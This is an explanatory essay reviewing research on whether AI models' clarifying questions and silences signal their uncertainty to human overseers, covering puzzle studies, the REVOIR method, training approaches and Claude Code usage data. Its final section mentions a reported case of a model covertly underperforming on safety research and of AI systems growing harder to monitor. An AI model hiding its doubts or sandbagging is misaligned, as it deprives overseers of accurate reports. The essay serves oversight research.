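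The models also seem to have different uncertainty thresholds for placing a piece. With images, GPT-4.1 placed pieces at an average stated uncertainty of 2.3 bits, roughly equivalent to an even split among five pieces. GPT-5 averaged only 1.4 bits even on the turns where it did not place a piece. The comparison is rough because the two models may report probabilities differently, but an overseer who has learned what it means when one model doesn't ask a question can't assume it means the same for another.

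Within each model, stated uncertainty correlated only weakly with not placing a piece (0.18 to 0.39). These correlations are an imperfect test of whether questions track uncertainty, because some of the replies that placed no piece were not questions.

Poelitz and colleagues also checked whether the models asked where a question would have helped, using mistakes in the recorded games to identify difficult turns. With images, the AI in those games had placed the wrong piece on 103 of the 220 turns they compared for GPT-5. GPT-5 asked on 23 of those 103 turns and on 13 of the other 117. A question from GPT-5 should therefore raise an overseer's estimate of the chance that a turn is difficult from 47 to 64 per cent, while silence should lower it only to 43 per cent. With text, GPT-5 asked about as often on easy turns as on difficult ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show a reliable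 pattern, and with images their silence left the estimate at 47 per cent.

These figures come from single replies to recorded conversations, so nobody answered the models' questions. A model that asked once and got a useful answer might have behaved differently on the next turn.

### How people read a model's stated doubts

In the same work, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the puzzle and decided whether to accept each placement. They could not see the pieces, and only 36 per cent of the placements were right. Separate groups saw different versions of the model's messages:

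| What the message contained | Wrong placements people accepted | Right placements people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original words | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus an expression of doubt wherever the model's stated uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |

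With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them only to mistakes. When the model's own stated uncertainty determined where they went, 29 fell on wrong placements and 13 on right ones. The expressions of doubt then carried very little information, because 69 per cent of them fell on mistakes and 64 per cent of all placements were mistakes anyway.

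People responded to the doubts anyway. They accepted 49 per cent of the correct placements that came with a misplaced doubt, compared with 87 per cent of the same placements without it. They also accepted slightly more of the mistakes that came with no doubt (62 per cent against 56), as expected if they took silence as reassurance, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

This experiment tested statements rather than questions. It suggests that an overseer will act on a model's expressed doubts whether or not those doubts track its errors, so someone has to confirm that they do before relying on them.

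### When people ask and when they act

A weak link between doubt and asking can be reasonable, because a sensible asker also weighs the burden of a question against the harm a mistake would do. In *Act or Clarify*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in people.

In the first experiment, 125 people answered questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one category, such as soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied how sure people could be of the customer's preference and whether there were two or four drinks in each category. With four, people asked more often when they were unsure of the preference. With two, they listed everything instead, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked.

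The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose, on average, by acting now instead of with full information. Suppose the right short list is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one 0, and a complete list 1 − δ, where δ is the trouble of going through it all. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely category. Giving the short list for the more likely category loses ε on average, and giving the complete list always loses δ. The expected regret of the best available answer is therefore the smaller of ε and δ. In the model, the chance of a clarifying question rises with this regret.

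For example, a bartender who has no idea what the customer wants (ε = 0.5) but has a short menu (δ = 0.1) has an expected regret of 0.1. A bartender who is 90 per cent sure of the customer's taste (ε = 0.1) and has a long menu (δ = 0.5) has the same expected regret. The model predicts that they will ask equally often, although one is far less certain than the other. If neither asks, an overseer who doesn't know the menu learns little about how much each bartender knows.

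A second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In the high-stakes versions, a mistake had serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated how likely they were to ask from 0 to 100. The rating rose by about 20 points when there was more than one option, but a third option made no difference. Higher stakes added about 4 points.

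So a person's question shows that they have some doubt but may not show how large it is, much as Simon's teachers could not tell a large doubt from a small one. These were ratings of imagined situations, and the effect of the stakes was small. Still, the results suggest that before interpreting a learner's silence, an overseer should check whether it had a safe alternative to asking and how much it stood to lose by being wrong.

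### Computing what a question is worth

Designers can restore a known link between doubt and asking by having the model estimate the value of a question before it asks. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR, which works in four steps:

1. The language model writes several guesses at what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
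2. To value acting now, the model drafts an action, scores it against each guess and takes the weighted average.
3. To value asking, the model drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the answers that users with the guessed intentions would give, revises its weights after each answer, and estimates how well it could then act. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and replying.
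4. The model asks the best question if asking is worth more than acting, and otherwise acts.

Suppose an assistant making breakfast gives a 60 per cent chance to the user wanting non-dairy milk and 40 per cent to dairy. If the right milk scores 1, the wrong milk scores 0 and asking subtracts 0.1, the expected score is 0.6 for acting now and 0.9 for asking, so the assistant asks. If the user would hardly mind the wrong milk, so that it scores 0.95, the expected score for acting rises to 0.98 and the assistant goes ahead without asking. The answer would supply 0.97 bits in both cases, so a learner that considered only expected information gain would value the two questions equally.

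Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on household cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences. On the factual questions, two alternative methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy with one model, GPT-5.4-mini, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when given examples of other users to learn from. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

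The researchers also ran ordinary prompted models that reason before they reply. GPT-5.4-mini asked for clarification very rarely when its reasoning setting was above "low". It seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. An overseer who turned up the reasoning setting might therefore see fewer questions even though the requests were just as ambiguous.

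REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards, because a correction would be just as useful as a reply to a question. A silent assistant may therefore have a serious doubt and be relying on the user to catch the mistake, which won't happen if the user takes the silence as confidence and doesn't check.

The method's weighted guesses are better for an overseer than its questions, because they are a written belief that anyone could inspect. As usual, though, an intention the model never generated gets no weight. The tests used simulated users, so they could not show what real people would infer from the questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave evaluation with real users to future work.

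### Training a model to ask valuable questions

REVOIR does its calculation during the conversation, whereas Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) build the value of a question into training in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, split it into details, hide between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, a small open model (Qwen3-8B), questions a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own full description.

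The reward is the share of hidden details the assistant recovered, as judged by a second model. The assistant attempts each request 32 times, and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Nobody has to rate the questions themselves, because a question raises the reward only by helping the assistant recover details.

When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. When it could not ask questions, the trained and untrained versions recovered similar shares (13.6 and 14.8 per cent), so training made it better at asking questions, not at guessing.

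The trained assistant did less well at learning when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked fewer than there were hidden details and recovered less. Its training had used a fixed number of questions, so it had no practice at stopping. An overseer who assumed that the assistant had what it needed once it stopped asking would often have been wrong.

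In a preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 rounds in which they tried to reproduce a photograph with the trained or untrained assistant. The trained assistant's images came closer to the photographs, although people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 for the untrained assistant. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but the rounds took less time.

The assistant in this study asked a question every turn until the person stopped, so no one could take its silence as a sign that it was certain. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stopped when they felt they had conveyed enough. If so, people were judging to some extent what the assistant still lacked, which is close to what an overseer does. But the researchers measured images, time and effort, and did not ask people what they thought the assistant was unsure about.

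Other training methods reward different things, which changes what a model's questions are evidence of. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much its answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. In one test with simulated customers, an untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task, and its success rate was slightly lower than with no questions. After training, it asked 1.3 per task and raised the rate from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent. The trained model's questions should be better evidence of a gap in what it knows, because it got no reward for questions that closed no gap.

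By contrast, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, judge whether a request needs clarifying partly by how much several models disagree in their answers to it. They pick the question that most reduces the disagreement and train a single model on these examples. When that model asks a question, an overseer learns that the request resembles ones on which other models disagreed, but the model asking may not have been uncertain itself.

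### Agents that stop to ask

Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

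This fits the idea that the agent asks more when it is less certain, but complexity is only a stand-in for uncertainty, since a complex task also offers more decisions to ask about. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a planning mode, may affect how often it asks.

The reasons for stopping also varied:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
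|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and it classed only about one in eight as a request to clarify what the person had asked for. Offering a choice between approaches may also reflect doubt about what the person wants, but a request for a password doesn't. An agent might also ask for approval when it is sure of its plan. An overseer who counted every stop as a sign of uncertainty about the person's wishes would therefore overestimate that uncertainty. Unlike Poelitz and colleagues, Anthropic did not compare the questions with a separate measure of the agent's doubt. It also did not test what users concluded from the questions.

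### Whether a model asks in order to inform

REVOIR asks a question when the answer would improve its next action, and the trained assistants learned to ask whatever earned a reward for recovering details or the user's goal. These aims are cooperative, since the user gets a better result, but they make the model a literal sender, and its designers did not set out to make it a pedagogic one. Nothing in these aims leads it to mention a doubt that wouldn't affect the task, or to ask about its most serious doubt when another question is more useful.

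The tests also provide little evidence about whether a model would conceal a doubt if it had a reason to. In the puzzles, image requests and cooking tasks, a model had nothing obvious to gain by hiding doubts from its user, so its silence probably came from misplaced confidence or a habit of answering. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. Neither report tested the questions models ask, so neither shows that models use questions to mislead, but they do make it unwise to assume that a model is cooperating in a setting where nobody has checked.

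Researchers could test this by adapting the puzzle study to give a model a reason to hide a particular doubt, such as a rule that ends its task if it admits to being unsure. They would then see whether it asked less about the doubts it reported separately. The separate report would need its own check, because a model that avoided a revealing question might also misstate its probabilities. Until such tests exist, an overseer is safer treating a model's question as a request for an answer, and measuring how uncertain that model has been in the past when it asked nothing.
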